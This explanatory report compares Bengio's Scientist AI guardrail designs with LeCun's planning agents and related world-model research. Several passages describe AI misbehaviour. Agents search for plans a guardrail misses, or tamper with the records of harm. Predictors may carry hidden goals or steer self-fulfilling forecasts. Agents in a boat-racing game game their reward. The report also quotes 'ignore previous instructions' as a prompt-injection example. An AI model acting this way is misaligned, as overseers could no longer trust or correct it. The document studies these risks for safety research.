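Bengio and colleagues give an example of what happens when the true theory has zero prior probability. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories considered are that it lands heads 90 percent of the time or 10 percent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the first theory by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. After 100 tosses, it would not be unusual to have ten more heads than tails, which gives odds of about 3.5 billion to one. Later, tails will lead by as much, and the odds will favor the second theory just as strongly. The system will keep switching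 between these two false theories, however much data it gets.

A prior over all programs is meant to prevent this, but a complete theory of the world would be too large to compute with. The researchers suggest basing bounds on partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong before a risky decision. In the conference version, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) added that this might remove the need for a single theory that gets everything right. They did not prove such a bound in the paper.

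### If the posterior is only approximate

In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a co-author expected most readers to object that obtaining the oracle is the hard part, and that getting honest estimates of harm may require solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The co-author agreed, and described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. The 2026 theorem concerns training such a predictor, which the 2024 paper assumes is already available.

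Bengio argues in the essay that the approximation can improve with more computation alone. This is true of the posterior for a given set of data. But more computation does not reveal the true theory's prior, and it does not give that theory the highest posterior probability if the data are not yet sufficient to do so.

Even with a good approximation, the guardrail has to find the cautious theory before every action. The researchers suggest sampling theories at a low temperature, which means raising their scores to a high power. In the pump example, the blocked outlet's product is 30 times that of the worn switch, and an exponent of 4 raises that ratio to 810,000. Such an exponent would distort an estimate of the posterior, but it doesn't change which theory scores highest. According to the paper, the plausible set is harder to approximate than the posterior, because deciding whether a theory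 belongs requires knowing the combined probability of every theory ranked above it.

An agent may also learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail misses one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that proposes actions at random will rarely get one past it, but an agent that searches through a million harmful plans will find about a hundred that the guardrail misses. The researchers list this as an open problem. In the abstract of the talk *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, Bengio asks whether training could create such loopholes in the estimated posterior by giving it an optimistic bias about harm.

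### If nobody can define or record harm

The theorems treat harm as a yes-or-no variable with a known probability under each theory. One way to calculate it is to separate what an action leads to from whether the result is harmful:

P(harm | x, τ) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, τ) × P(harm | s′)

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, and the sum runs over every possible next situation s′. A language model might supply the second factor from written rules, but the researchers warn that it could be unreliable. They would prefer the system to consider several interpretations of harm, as in Bengio's February proposal. The worst-case bound would then apply to interpretations too, so the guardrail would follow the strictest plausible one.

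The record of harm can also be wrong. As long as the records are accurate, a theory that predicts when harm occurs fits the data as well as one that predicts when someone records it. If an agent tampers with the records, the data will favor the second theory, and the system will learn not to count unrecorded harm as harm. The paper suggests defining tampering itself as a harm. The guardrail could then try to block the first attempt, while the data are still accurate.

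### If caution blocks everything

An upper bound on the probability of harm can be valid but useless, as when a guardrail always reports a probability of 1. The researchers admit that some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large data set and still label harmless actions as harmful, and they have not bounded how much this would hamper an agent. They suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior, as in Cohen's work. Cohen and Hutter proved that their pessimistic agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. This would keep a cautious agent from being useless, but the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will do better than its mentor.

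## The Scientist AI design of 2025 and its revision in 2026

The 2024 bounds on harm depend on knowing the posterior probability of every theory. In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues published a plan for building a system that approximates these probabilities. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to carry out this research.

Bengio and colleagues proposed three uses for the system. Scientists could use it to find explanations and design experiments, for example in medicine. It could check an AI agent's proposed actions and block the dangerous ones, so the plan could still help if other developers kept building agents. Researchers could also use it to work out how to build superintelligent AI safely, a task that Bengio's group considers particularly dangerous to give to agents.

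### Intelligence without goals

The paper divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, building on work by the physicist Max Tegmark and by Bengio's former student David Krueger. Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three to pose the loss-of-control risks that worry them. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent and want many things, but has no way to act. A self-driving car acts and has a goal, but has little knowledge beyond driving.

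On this argument, removing Scientist AI's goals should be enough by itself. The design also limits it to reporting probabilities, because agency comes in degrees and either restriction might be incomplete.

Bengio and colleagues define a goal as a preference between otherwise equal outcomes. A forecaster whose prior and data determine a single correct probability cannot have such a preference. A language model trained only to predict text has no goals of its own in this sense, but it learns to continue text written by people who do. A prompt can lead it to write like someone who lies or wants to avoid being shut down, and later reinforcement learning can add goals directly. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to keep prediction as the task but have the system predict whether a statement is true instead of what a person would write next.

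### The world model and the inference machine

The world model generates theories in the form of causal graphs whose variables are statements, written in ordinary or formal language. The inference machine receives a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X. Bengio and Hu proposed this division in 2023. The idea that statements have few direct causes goes back to the consciousness prior. Training the inference machine on examples that the world model generates resembles the sleep phase of the Helmholtz machine.

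The probability that a statement is true differs from the probability that a language model will produce its words. A language model might give "The pump stopped" a probability of 0.2 as the next sentence, and "The pump quit" 0.05. Neither number is the probability that the pump stopped. Scientist AI would assign one probability to the event, however someone describes it. It could also multiply the probabilities of the steps in an argument. If the first step is 90 percent likely to be true, and the second is 80 percent likely given the first, there is a 72 percent chance that both are true.

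Both components represent uncertainty. The world model keeps several weighted theories, and the inference machine averages over them. Its answer is still an approximation, and Bengio and colleagues call the resulting doubt "computational uncertainty" because more computation can reduce it without new data. They suggest putting a confidence interval around each probability. If the estimated chance of harm is 1.5 percent but the upper limit is 3 percent, a cautious guardrail with a 2 percent threshold would reject the action.

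The world model also depends on the inference machine. Weighing a theory requires the likelihood of the data under it, which is often too hard to calculate exactly, so the inference machine has to estimate it. The estimate will tend to be too low for theories that require a lot of computation. Bengio and colleagues see this as an advantage. Quantum physics covers large molecules in principle, but chemistry gives predictions that a computer can finish calculating, so the system would come to rely on chemistry there. But the bias has a drawback, as does a similar bias in the Helmholtz machine. The system could also give less probability to a real danger because it is hard to simulate.

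Bengio and colleagues write that the inference machinery "could build on" GFlowNets, but they do not commit to them as the training method. Their plan, which contains no equations, also mentions training methods from diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. They require an objective that reaches its minimum only at the correct probabilities. They cite the experiments on causal graphs as evidence that a network can sample theories from an approximate posterior, and those on chains of thought as a model for reasoning at run time. They concede that the work on theories covered narrow subjects and used networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems, and that no one has yet shown how to scale it up.

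### When an answer changes the outcome

A system that only answers questions can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. Suppose savers withdraw their money when they read a forecast that their bank will probably fail. Forecasts of a 5 percent and a 95 percent chance of failure might then both turn out to be accurate, so a forecaster could choose either one. Training that rewarded long-run accuracy would also favor answers that made the world easier to predict.

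This is the most serious objection to the 2025 design, because it applies even to a perfect forecaster. Bengio and colleagues answer that the system would train on a fixed dataset, with no feedback from the world, and keep no memory between questions. Users could also ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, in which case the question about the bank has only one correct answer.

They acknowledge that training doesn't determine the answers to such hypothetical questions when the data rule out the premise. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X, which becomes 0/0 if X is impossible. Any answer then satisfies the training objective, so the system regains the freedom to choose that the design was supposed to remove. They suggest having a second copy of the system check whether showing an answer could do harm. Even when the hypothetical is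 consistent, a forecast for a world in which nobody reads it may be wrong once people do.

### Separating claims from facts

In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a revised design with a mathematical argument for its safety. Before training, a process called contextualization turns all the data into statements that are definitely true. If a website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the process records that this website made the claim, and when. Similarly, "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is true if he said it. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the data as facts.

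The 2025 plan already treated a claim's truth as a possible cause of someone writing it. In the 2026 revision, the form of the data separates whether a claim is true from the fact that someone wrote it, so the network doesn't have to learn the distinction itself.

The engineer gave the blocked outlet a probability of 0.1, and a technician now tells her that it is blocked. If he would say so 90 percent of the time when it was blocked and 5 percent of the time when it wasn't, the probability rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or two thirds. If the system had recorded his claim as a fact, the probability would be 1. If the claim came instead from a salesman who would make it either way because he wants to sell her a new outlet, the probability would stay at 0.1.

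Most of what people write is claims, so the network will rarely see a statement recorded as a fact and might treat "X is true" as another way of saying that people believe X. In response to this concern, Bengio and colleagues say that whenever someone claims X, training must also consider the truth of X as a possible explanation for the claim. A blocked outlet can explain the technician's remark, the high pressure reading and next week's repair bill, so a network that represents the blockage itself has a simpler account of the data.

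They present this as an assumption to test. It is more plausible for blocked outlets than for popular myths, which thousands of people may have copied from one another. For such myths, the system would have to work out how the claim spread instead of counting the people who repeat it.

Contextualization exists only as a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm. Mistakes at this stage could be serious, since a faulty gauge reading recorded as a fact would be treated from the start as more certain than it should be. Bengio and colleagues recommend checking data quality and taking more care where errors are likely. They also expect contextualization to give some protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. The words "ignore previous instructions" would be recorded as something that someone wrote. They have not shown how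 well this would work.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

The revised system has two learned parts. The Predictor, written Q, estimates the probability that a statement y is true given x and the data. It can answer in a single pass (System 1). For harder questions (System 2), the Explainer proposes a few unobserved statements that might matter. The Predictor draws a truth value for each according to its probability, then estimates y with those values fixed. Repeating this K times and averaging gives

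Q(y | x) ≈ [Q(y | x, z₁) + … + Q(y | x, z_K)] / K

where each z is one set of proposed statements with their truth values. In the pump example, y is that a restart causes harm, and the Explainer might propose "The outlet is blocked." After the technician's report, this comes out true in about two of every three draws. The probability of harm is 0.9 if the outlet is blocked and about 0.003 if it isn't, so the average is about 0.60.

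The Explainer resembles the GFlowNet that proposed chains of thought in 2023, but it outputs separate statements, and the Predictor can assign a probability to each one. The Explainer plays no part in evaluating whether they are true. It could propose a persuasive but false argument, but that argument would have little influence if the Predictor gave its steps low probabilities.

In the 2025 design, a theory that the world model never generates has no influence on the answer. In the revision, if the Explainer leaves out the outlet, an accurate Predictor still allows for a blockage when it estimates the harm. This is an improvement, but it may not remove the problem of missing modes, because the Predictor learns about unobserved causes largely from the statements the Explainer proposes during training. It may therefore learn little about a cause the Explainer always leaves out.

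### Training that takes no account of consequences

The "disinterested" Predictor of the title has no stake in the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues try to ensure this with consequence-invariant training, in which the training objective, the network updates and the choice among saved versions may depend only on the prior and a fixed data set. The developers may ask the Predictor what effects its answers would have, but they may not train it or select a version based on those effects. Later observations can be included in a larger data set for a new training run.

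One of their examples shows why the rule about saved versions matters. A counter moves one step to the right or left at a time, and the published forecast influences the direction. If the forecast chance of a step to the right is between 25 and 75 percent, it becomes the actual chance, so every forecast in that range is correct. A Predictor that always forecasts 50 percent has an average loss of 1 bit per step, while one that always forecasts 75 percent has an average loss of 0.81 bits, because its forecasts make the counter more predictable. Developers who kept the version with the better record after release would choose the one that pushes the counter to the right.

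The formal definition uses symmetry. If the prior assigns equal probability to a future and to the same future with left and right swapped everywhere, training must treat a Predictor and its mirror image alike. A Predictor that is its own mirror image cannot steer the counter toward +5 from both +3 and −3, because if it pushes right at +3, it must push left at −3. This turns the 2025 definition of a goal, as a preference between outcomes on an equal footing, into a mathematical condition.

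Bengio and colleagues point out two limits to this protection. The Predictor could still steer the counter toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The condition also applies only where the prior has a suitable symmetry. Swapping an event with its absence usually does not provide one, because the two are rarely equally probable and affect everything else differently.

The revision also handles self-fulfilling answers differently. The Predictor treats the release of an answer as an intervention and predicts its effects. The released probability q should satisfy

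q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

so that it is still correct after people have seen it. In the bank example, both 5 and 95 percent may pass this test. A separate program, called the scaffold, then chooses between them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as picking the answer with the lower predicted harm. Somebody still has to choose which forecast comes true, but the choice no longer takes place inside the network.

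### The safety theorem

Even with an honest objective, training might by chance produce a Predictor that hides dangers. The 2026 theorem, like Bengio's earlier argument about predictors with agency, relies on dangerous predictors being rare, but it also accounts for how much training favors them.

The designers first name a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by a set amount or more. Because the guardrail uses log-odds, a rise from one in a million to two in a million counts about as much as a rise from 1 to 2 percent. A Predictor is dangerous if its answers, taken together, would still raise the log-odds of H above a second limit. This is assessed using the exact posterior, since nobody knows the true probabilities.

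Next, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. The theorem uses two numbers:

- **R** is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random.
- **C** is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within any band.

The conclusion is that, at every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

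In the proof, the dangerous share of each band after training is at most C times its original value, which was at most R, so it is at most C × R. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1, which is true of any probability and so provides no guarantee.

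Nearly everything therefore depends on whether R and C are small. To argue that R is small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. Serious harm to 100 users might require it to misjudge 100 dangerous replies per user. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 mistakes is 10^−20,000. They stress that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But a neural network's mistakes usually have common causes. A network that had learned to treat flattery as harmless might make all 10,000, so R could be much larger than the example suggests.

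C should be small because training contains no signal that points toward H. The proof does not use consequence-invariance, which only makes this premise plausible. Training could still favor dangerous Predictors by accident if they shared some property that it rewards.

The wider safety argument also requires the exact posterior to be safe behind the guardrail. Answers that each carry an acceptable risk can together carry an unacceptable one, as the exploding bandit showed in 2024. Bengio and colleagues say that developers have to check or assume that the risks do not accumulate in this way. If they don't, and the Predictor approaches the posterior as computation grows, a simpler result shows that the system becomes safe in the limit. The theorem is meant for the period before the Predictor converges.

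### Hidden goals and other gaps

Many of the early readers' worries about hidden goals also apply to the revision. A network might contain a process that gives sensible explanations and distorts only the answers that matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer's statements have to improve the predictions, and that training penalizes probabilities that contradict one another. A false answer would therefore need a chain of false probabilities to support it. They accept that this doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a network may encode beliefs that it cannot express in statements. For that case they rely on the theorem, and therefore on the hope that R and C are small.

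A related worry is that the posterior might assign high probability to a theory in which a hostile agent secretly shapes the data. They answer that such a theory would predict the agent's harmful acts, which would raise the estimate of harm and make the guardrail stricter. This works if the theory describes the agent explicitly, but it is less convincing if the theory fits all past data and wrongly predicts that future actions will be safe, since the past data cannot count against it. They do require future events to follow mechanisms that also operate in the past, which makes such theories harder to construct but may not rule them out.

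Bengio and colleagues answer the objection that useful AI has to act by arguing that the scaffold can search databases, run programs and pass the results to the Predictor as evidence. The goals would then be in code that people can read. But the researchers leave the safety of agents built this way to later work.

They also do not cover harm from honest mistakes, misuse, deliberately manipulated data or interactions between several Predictors. The data may contain too little information to recognize a danger, so even a Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly could approve a disastrous action.

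### What changed between the two versions

| Part | Earlier source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating explanations | GFlowNets that sample causal graphs | World model, which also weights its theories | Explainer, which only proposes statements |
| Answering questions | Trained inference since the Helmholtz machine | Inference machine | Predictor |
| Slow reasoning | System 2 program, chains of thought | Optional explanations at run time | Averaging over the Explainer's statements |
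| Claims and truth | Latent-variable models | The system learns the difference | The data mark the difference |
| Training method | GFlowNets | GFlowNets suggested, alternatives allowed | Any objective whose only minimum is the posterior |
| Starting point | Large language models | An existing model for the first guardrail, a new one later | A new model |
| Self-fulfilling answers | Research on question-answering AI | Ask as if nobody will see the answer | Predict the effects of releasing it |
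| Main safety argument | Convergence to the Bayesian answer | More computation brings the system closer to the posterior | Training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor |

The 2026 revision kept the posterior as the target, along with the preference for short theories, the lack of memory between questions and the guardrail. It renamed the "inference machine" the "Predictor" and mostly left it unchanged. The world model changed more, because no part of the system now has to write out a complete causal model of the world. The posterior still covers such models, and the Predictor supplies all the probabilities.

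The revision keeps some of the separation between knowledge and inference as an option. Bengio and colleagues suggest training the Predictor's explanations on past data and then training its forecasts to agree with them. They would block corrections in the opposite direction, so that a forecast could never change the system's explanations of the past.

GFlowNets have almost disappeared from the design. The 2026 paper cites the work on causal graphs as an early implementation and that on chains of thought as a parallel to the Explainer. However, its safety argument would also apply to another method that met the same requirements.

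The revision contains no experiments, and the 2025 plan relied on the earlier small-scale ones. Bengio and colleagues describe tests that others could run. One compares a network's answers about whether X is true with its answers about whether someone claimed X, and checks that the answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation. Another trains many networks and searches for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would show that R is not small, but finding none would not prove that R is small. They also suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data to see whether it becomes more accurate and safer, although their safety argument would not cover a Predictor that started from such a model.

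## Why other world-model researchers build agents

Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents to later work. Most other researchers who want AI to learn a world model plan to build it into an agent from the start. The best known of them, Yann LeCun, described a complete design for such an agent in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), and thanked Bengio for his comments on the manuscript.

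### Common ground

LeCun and Bengio both want networks to predict concepts instead of raw data. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview, LeCun gives the example of the gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without using the positions of individual molecules. A network that has to predict every pixel of the next video frame can't leave out details that nobody could know, such as how each leaf beside a road will move.

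Like Bengio, LeCun uses Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thought. His agent can plan slowly or react in a single pass. It learns to react by imitating the results of its own planning, a form of amortized inference.

LeCun and Bengio differ over probabilities. A language model can give a probability to each word because its vocabulary is limited. LeCun argues that no one can do this for every possible video frame, so his models use an "energy", a number that is low when a prediction fits the observations and higher when it doesn't. Unlike probabilities, energies don't have to add up to 1. Bengio needs probabilities because his guardrail compares them with a threshold. He avoids LeCun's problem by having his model predict whether statements are true.

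Both also doubt that predicting the next word is enough. In 2022, LeCun objected that language models had no abstract latent variables for considering several interpretations or searching for a good plan. This objection is weaker now that models write chains of thought and some systems generate many answers and select the best. LeCun told Manyika that this is a "very primitive form" of search. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a survey of the alternatives, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

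It also describes mixed evidence on whether next-word predictors learn world models. A small language model trained only on move lists from the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. Another network gave nearly perfect driving directions for New York, but the map researchers recovered from it contained many impossible streets. LeCun still maintained in an April 2026 lecture, reported by Brown University (2026), that almost no current agents can predict the outcomes of their actions.

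### How LeCun's agent chooses an action

The design has six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, the world model predicts future states, and the cost module scores them. The actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for each task. When the agent plans, it goes through these steps:

1. Perception turns an observation x into a state, s₀ = Enc(x).
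2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a₀, a₁ and so on.
3. The world model predicts the result of each action, sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).
4. The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and repeats steps 3 to 5 until it finds a good plan.
6. The agent carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

The cost of a state has two parts:

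C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The intrinsic costs, ICᵢ, play the role of pain or hunger and are written in code that training cannot change. The critic terms, TCⱼ, are trained to predict later intrinsic costs, so that the agent doesn't have to simulate the distant future every time. The configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ.

Suppose such an agent runs the pump. One intrinsic cost is 1 for every hour the pump is idle, and another is 10 for every bar of pressure above 7 (the figures are invented).

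| Plan | Prediction | Idle cost | Pressure cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart now | 9 bar | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Clear the outlet, then restart | One idle hour, then 5 bar | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent clears the outlet. If its world model misses the blockage and predicts 5 bar either way, restarting now has a cost of 0, so the agent restarts. A missing mode is therefore as dangerous for this agent as for Bengio's guardrail. LeCun wants the world model to make several predictions by varying a latent variable, but acknowledges that the paper describes no systematic way to search through them.

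In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, so an agent has to try an action to learn its reward. A self-driving car might need thousands of trials to learn that taking a turn too fast makes it skid. LeCun's agent can predict the skid and calculate its cost without trying the turn. Because every module is differentiable, the actor can also calculate which change to the plan would lower the cost.

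### Whether people can specify goals safely

LeCun's safety argument depends on the fixed intrinsic costs. He thinks it is easier to write an objective than to program every behavior, and that an agent with an objective can adapt when conditions change. Safety guardrails would be additional cost terms. He says the intrinsic costs have to be immutable to keep the agent from drifting toward bad behavior, and that the configurator should adjust them only in simple ways.

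In slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) aims for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning." Fine-tuning can cover only some of the questions a language model will receive. A planning agent would use the same cost functions to evaluate the predicted results of every new plan, including plans unlike any in its training.

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* says that explicit planning would also make the agent easier to inspect, but points out that LeCun never specifies the guardrail terms. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the difficulty lies in the intrinsic cost module itself.

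LeCun suggests, for example, a cost that makes human pain unpleasant to the agent. The cost's code is fixed, but its input is a list of numbers from a trained network, and someone has to work out which patterns in that list mean a person is in pain. If a second network learns to recognize them, it may be wrong in unfamiliar situations, and the actor will search for plans with a low cost.

Adding costs together also lets the agent trade safety against time. If clearing the outlet took 30 hours, that plan would cost 30 and the dangerous restart only 20, so the agent would choose the restart. Bengio's guardrail would still block the restart, because the guardrail depends only on the probability of harm. Designers could raise the penalty, but if it were large enough, even a tiny chance of high pressure would keep the pump off. Choosing the penalty is therefore much like choosing Bengio's threshold.

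The best evidence against LeCun's argument comes from simpler agents. In an early OpenAI experiment that Transformer describes, agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. People had written the reward, and the agents could not change it. Immutable goals prevent drift, but they don't help if the designers wrote down the wrong goal. Some of the drives LeCun suggests, such as keeping energy supplies full and influencing the state of the world, could cause trouble even if they worked as intended, because they would give an agent reasons to seek resources and control.

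The guardrail also needs a broad world model. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that the unforeseen effects of AI fall on human society as much as on the physical world, so a model that predicts only physical consequences will miss many of them. This is a problem for Bengio's guardrail, but a greater one for models that learn mostly from video.

LeCun's paper contains no experiments. A useful test would give a guarded agent increasing amounts of computation for planning and measure what share of its low-cost plans people consider harmful. If LeCun is right, that share should stay low or fall as computation increases. If it rises, the agent is exploiting flaws in its cost function. LeCun himself is not worried, judging by the title of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

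### From video to a robot arm

The most direct test of LeCun's planner so far is *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), from his group at Meta. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture. An encoder turns each piece of video into an abstract representation, and a predictor learns to predict one representation from another. Prediction would be trivial if the encoder gave every video the same representation, so the training method has to prevent that.

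The researchers trained the network on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, including its movements. To give the robot a task, they showed it a picture of the goal. The planner tried many possible movements in the model and chose one whose predicted representation was close to that of the goal picture. The robot made that movement, and the planner planned again.

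They tested it in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 percent. Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating demonstrations, succeeded in 15 and 10 percent of trials. When the task was only to grasp a box, the planner succeeded in 25 percent of trials. For the longer tasks, people had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps, so the robot did not plan those steps itself.

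This supports LeCun's claim that a network can learn most of what it needs by watching. It also partly supports Bengio, because the model learned entirely from recordings, without its own trial and error. The recordings did contain interventions, since people had moved the arms. The experiment did not test LeCun's safety argument, because the cost function measured only the distance from the goal picture.

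LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* in Financial Express. The company is developing world models that predict the results of actions. *Europe's $1B AI bet* (IO+, 2026) lists industrial control, robotics and healthcare among their intended uses.

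### Models that exist to train a policy

In another line of research, reinforcement learning agents practice inside a world model. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularized this idea with *World Models* (2018). One network compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers, a second predicted the next list after each action, and a small controller chose the actions.

In one experiment, the controller had to dodge fireballs in a version of the game *Doom*. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, and an average of 750 counted as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the model and then moved it to the real game. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's predictions are.

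| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.0 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |

Random play scored 210. At the lowest temperature, the model got stuck predicting that the monsters would not shoot, so the controller learned a strategy that worked almost perfectly in the model but was useless in the game. Bengio worries about models that miss modes and agents that exploit a guardrail's mistakes, and this experiment measured an example of both. Raising the temperature made the model less certain, which helped, but the researchers could find the right temperature only by testing in the real game.

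Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed the approach further in *Dream to Control* (2019), which introduced an agent called Dreamer. Dreamer simulates short sequences of events in an abstract space and uses them to train both its policy and an estimate of later reward. On 20 simulated control tasks, such as walking, with only images as input, it averaged 823 out of 1,000 after 5 million steps in the environment. D4PG, a strong method without a world model, averaged 786 after 100 million steps. A later version of Dreamer learned without human examples to collect diamonds in the game *Minecraft*, which takes a long series of steps.

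Dreamer keeps adding its own experience to the training data, so its model improves in the situations that its policy encounters. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat this mutual support between model and policy as central and judge a world model by the quality of the decisions it makes possible. By that standard, accuracy about situations an agent avoids has little value. But Scientist AI needs that accuracy, because its guardrail has to estimate the harm from actions that nobody should try.

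### Whether useful knowledge requires acting

The writer Gwern Branwen made the general case for agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He uses "tool AI" to mean a system that only informs people and leaves the actions to them, and he gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete such systems. First, a business that has to wait for a person to approve every action will be slower than one that doesn't. Second, choosing actions also makes a system better at learning and thinking, because it can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and when to stop.

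A learner that chooses its own tests can need far fewer of them. Suppose a valve opens at an unknown pressure between 0 and 10 bar, and the learner wants to find that pressure to within a hundredth of a bar. It needs ten tests if it tests the middle of the remaining range each time, compared with about 2,000 if someone else picks the pressures at random.

LeCun's position is less extreme. He distinguishes five ways to gather information: watching passively, directing one's attention, watching someone else act, moving one's sensors and acting oneself. He says the main open question is how much a system can learn from each. He told Manyika that astronomers built good predictive models without being able to influence the planets. But he also wants future systems to be curious, meaning that they take actions whose results they can't predict with confidence. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to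 make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the planned training as mostly observation, with less frequent interaction.

Bengio's design answers Gwern's second argument by separating the choice of what to find out from any preference about the world. The Explainer already selects which statements to consider, and learns to do so by improving predictions. Experiments could be chosen in a similar way. In the valve example, the Predictor can estimate the probability that the valve opens at each pressure, given the results so far, and a short program can pick the pressure where that probability is closest to one half, which finds the answer in the same ten tests.

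The Predictor and the program together behave like an agent that seeks information, and some experiments are dangerous. For example, the most informative way to find out what happens when someone restarts a blocked pump may be to restart one, which could be dangerous. So the guardrail would have to check each experiment as it would any other action.

Bengio has since added agents to his plan. He told Wiblin that his presentations, which focused on non-agentic predictors, could have made this clearer. His agent would resemble LeCun's, since both designs combine a model that predicts the effects of actions with a program that chooses which actions to take.

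Gwern's economic argument is harder to answer. Each check takes time and computation, and each rejected action may help a competitor that skips the check. A better design can reduce these disadvantages but probably not remove them, which is one reason Bengio also wants regulation.

Researchers could test how much acting contributes to knowledge by giving two learners the same computation and the same number of observations. One would choose its own experiments, and the other would learn from a fixed record of experiments chosen by people. Both would then predict the effects of interventions that neither had seen. V-JEPA 2 suggests that the second learner could do well at moving cups. But the guarantees in the theorems on recovering latent causes often failed when the data lacked an intervention on even one variable, so the result would depend heavily on which interventions the record included.

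### Why capable agents contain world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can't be good at a wide range of long tasks without a world model. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt concerned agents that keep succeeding when causal mechanisms change. The new theorem holds even if the environment always follows the same rules.

It assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals that consist of up to n stages. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then work out the probability p that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

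√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose pressing a button starts the pump with probability 0.7. The agent must choose between two goals: the pump starts at most r times in 100 attempts, or it starts more than r times. Its first action shows which goal it chose. A good agent picks "more" if r is 50 and "at most" if r is 90. Its choice switches when r is about 70, which reveals that the probability is about 0.7.

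With a perfect agent (δ = 0), the formula limits the error to about 0.065 when n = 101 and about 0.0065 when n = 10,001. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents pursuing only immediate outcomes don't need to contain a world model.

The theorem therefore supports the researchers who put world models into agents, but it makes LeCun's claim that current agents lack them harder to defend. If an agent built on a language model could achieve enough long and varied goals in such an environment, it would contain a world model even though nobody designed one. Real agents don't meet the theorem's conditions for every goal, so we can't use it to judge how good their models are.

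The converse does not follow, because something can have a world model without being an agent. A printed table of all the transition probabilities is a perfect world model for this environment, but it takes no actions. The table also contains no goal, since one planning program can use it to keep the pump running and another to keep the pump off.

The table contains everything either program needs to know about the environment. The theorem therefore does not rule out a model without goals, which Scientist AI requires, but someone could still add a planner to such a model. The theorem also does not cover how a system learns its model, or whether training a large network to predict might produce goals as a side effect.

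### Whether a predictor stays free of goals

LeCun's safety argument depends as much as Bengio's on whether training can give a world model hidden goals. In his design, the cost module is supposed to contain all the goals and the world model only to predict. If the world model had hidden goals, it might predict harmless results for harmful plans, and the fixed cost functions would then give those plans low costs.

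Bengio compares his predictor to the laws of physics, which describe what will happen without favoring any outcome. Consequence-invariant training uses only fixed data and is meant to give a trained network the same neutrality. LeCun's world model and Dreamer's both learn from data that their agents' actions helped create, so neither has this protection.

There is some indirect evidence that starting from prediction is safer. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that language models probably inherit something close to ordinary human values from their training text, while an agent that learned only from its own rewards could develop much stranger ones. This is a reason to learn from human data first, but it doesn't show that the resulting predictor has no goals.

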